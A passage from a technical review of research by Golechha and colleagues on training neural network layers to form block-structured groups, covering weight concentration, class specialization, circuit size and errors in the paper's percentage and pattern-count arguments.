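### Training a layer to have blocks

Ordinary layers had no clear blocks, so Golechha and colleagues tried to create them in 2024. They trained networks for one epoch, chose groups with BSGC, and then trained for ten more epochs with an added reward for weight inside the groups. The in-group share reached 0.99, and the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones.

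In the 2025 experiments, the choice of groups hardly mattered. Groups from gradient-based BSGC gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training, so Golechha and colleagues used arbitrary groups of neighbouring units. With these, two epochs of further training raised Pythia's in-group share to between 0.95 and 0.98. A single-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 without errors, and every component split completely into blocks. Its embeddings resembled those of an ordinary network trained on the same task, which suggests that both had learned the same algorithm.

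Even when the blocks hold a high share of the squared weight, many small connections can remain outside them. With four groups, three quarters of the weights lie outside the blocks. If the blocks hold 0.966 of the squared weight, the typical weight outside them is still about 11% of the size of one inside. If the inside and outside weights have the same shape of distribution, those outside carry about 25% of the total absolute weight. For Pythia with eight groups, the figure is 39%. Typical interference between groups would be small, but many inputs from other groups acting in the same direction could still change a unit's response considerably.

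#### Specialization

In the 2024 paper, Golechha and colleagues reported that the groups specialized. They tested whether a group was sufficient for recognizing a class by setting the activations of all other groups to zero, and whether it was necessary by removing only that group. In one CIFAR-10 network, a single group was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks.

In 2025, Golechha and colleagues applied the same tests to ordinary networks divided into groups, and found that these groups specialized in classes too. Training for blocks had not increased specialization, so they withdrew the earlier conclusion. They also trained Gemma further on chemistry questions, with and without blocks. Neither version had groups that specialized in particular topics, and the version with blocks performed worse.

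The paper's results for GPT-2 small are hard to use because it interprets them in two opposite ways. According to the main text, only one or two of the four groups could predict most words by themselves in the model with blocks, compared with three or four in the ordinary model. The appendix describes the same chart as a count of the groups that fail, which would mean that more groups could predict words by themselves in the model with blocks than in the ordinary model. Another chart shows that for about 80% of the samples, no single group in the model with blocks could predict correctly.

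#### Circuit size

Training for blocks produced smaller circuits. The researchers found the circuit for each class by repeatedly removing connections that the network did not need to recognize that class. On CIFAR-10, the circuits of ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those of networks with blocks. On MNIST, the published figures for the ten digits average about 38% more.

Golechha and colleagues argue that this shows the network reorganized and did not just lose the weights that the penalty suppressed. They count 1,024 weights between groups, or 0.37% of the CIFAR-10 network's 271,424 parameters, which seems too few to matter. But 1,024 is the number of weights inside the groups (4 × 16 × 16) in a 64 by 64 layer with four equal groups. The other 3,072 weights are between groups, so the correct share is 1.1%.

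The number of suppressed weights should also be compared with the size of the circuits, rather than with the size of the whole network. The circuits contain at most about 2,700 weights (1% of the parameters), fewer than the 3,072 that the penalty suppresses. Much of the reduction could therefore come from suppressed weights that would otherwise have belonged to the circuits. Counting only the circuit weights outside the penalized layer would show whether the rest of the network also changed.

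The paper's theoretical argument for simplicity is also doubtful. A ReLU layer behaves linearly as long as the same units stay active, so the number of possible on/off patterns limits how complicated its function can be. Golechha and colleagues add the groups' pattern counts, which gives a much smaller total than for an undivided layer. But the counts should be multiplied, because any pattern in one group can occur with any pattern in the others. Four groups of 16 units allow up to $(2^{16})^4=2^{64}$ patterns, the same limit as for an undivided layer of 64 units.

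Zhang hypothesizes that training for blocks led to smaller circuits, and pruning did not, because training can organize a computation around the groups while the computation is forming. Pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Zhang proposes testing this hypothesis by training the same architecture with sparse weights from the start.
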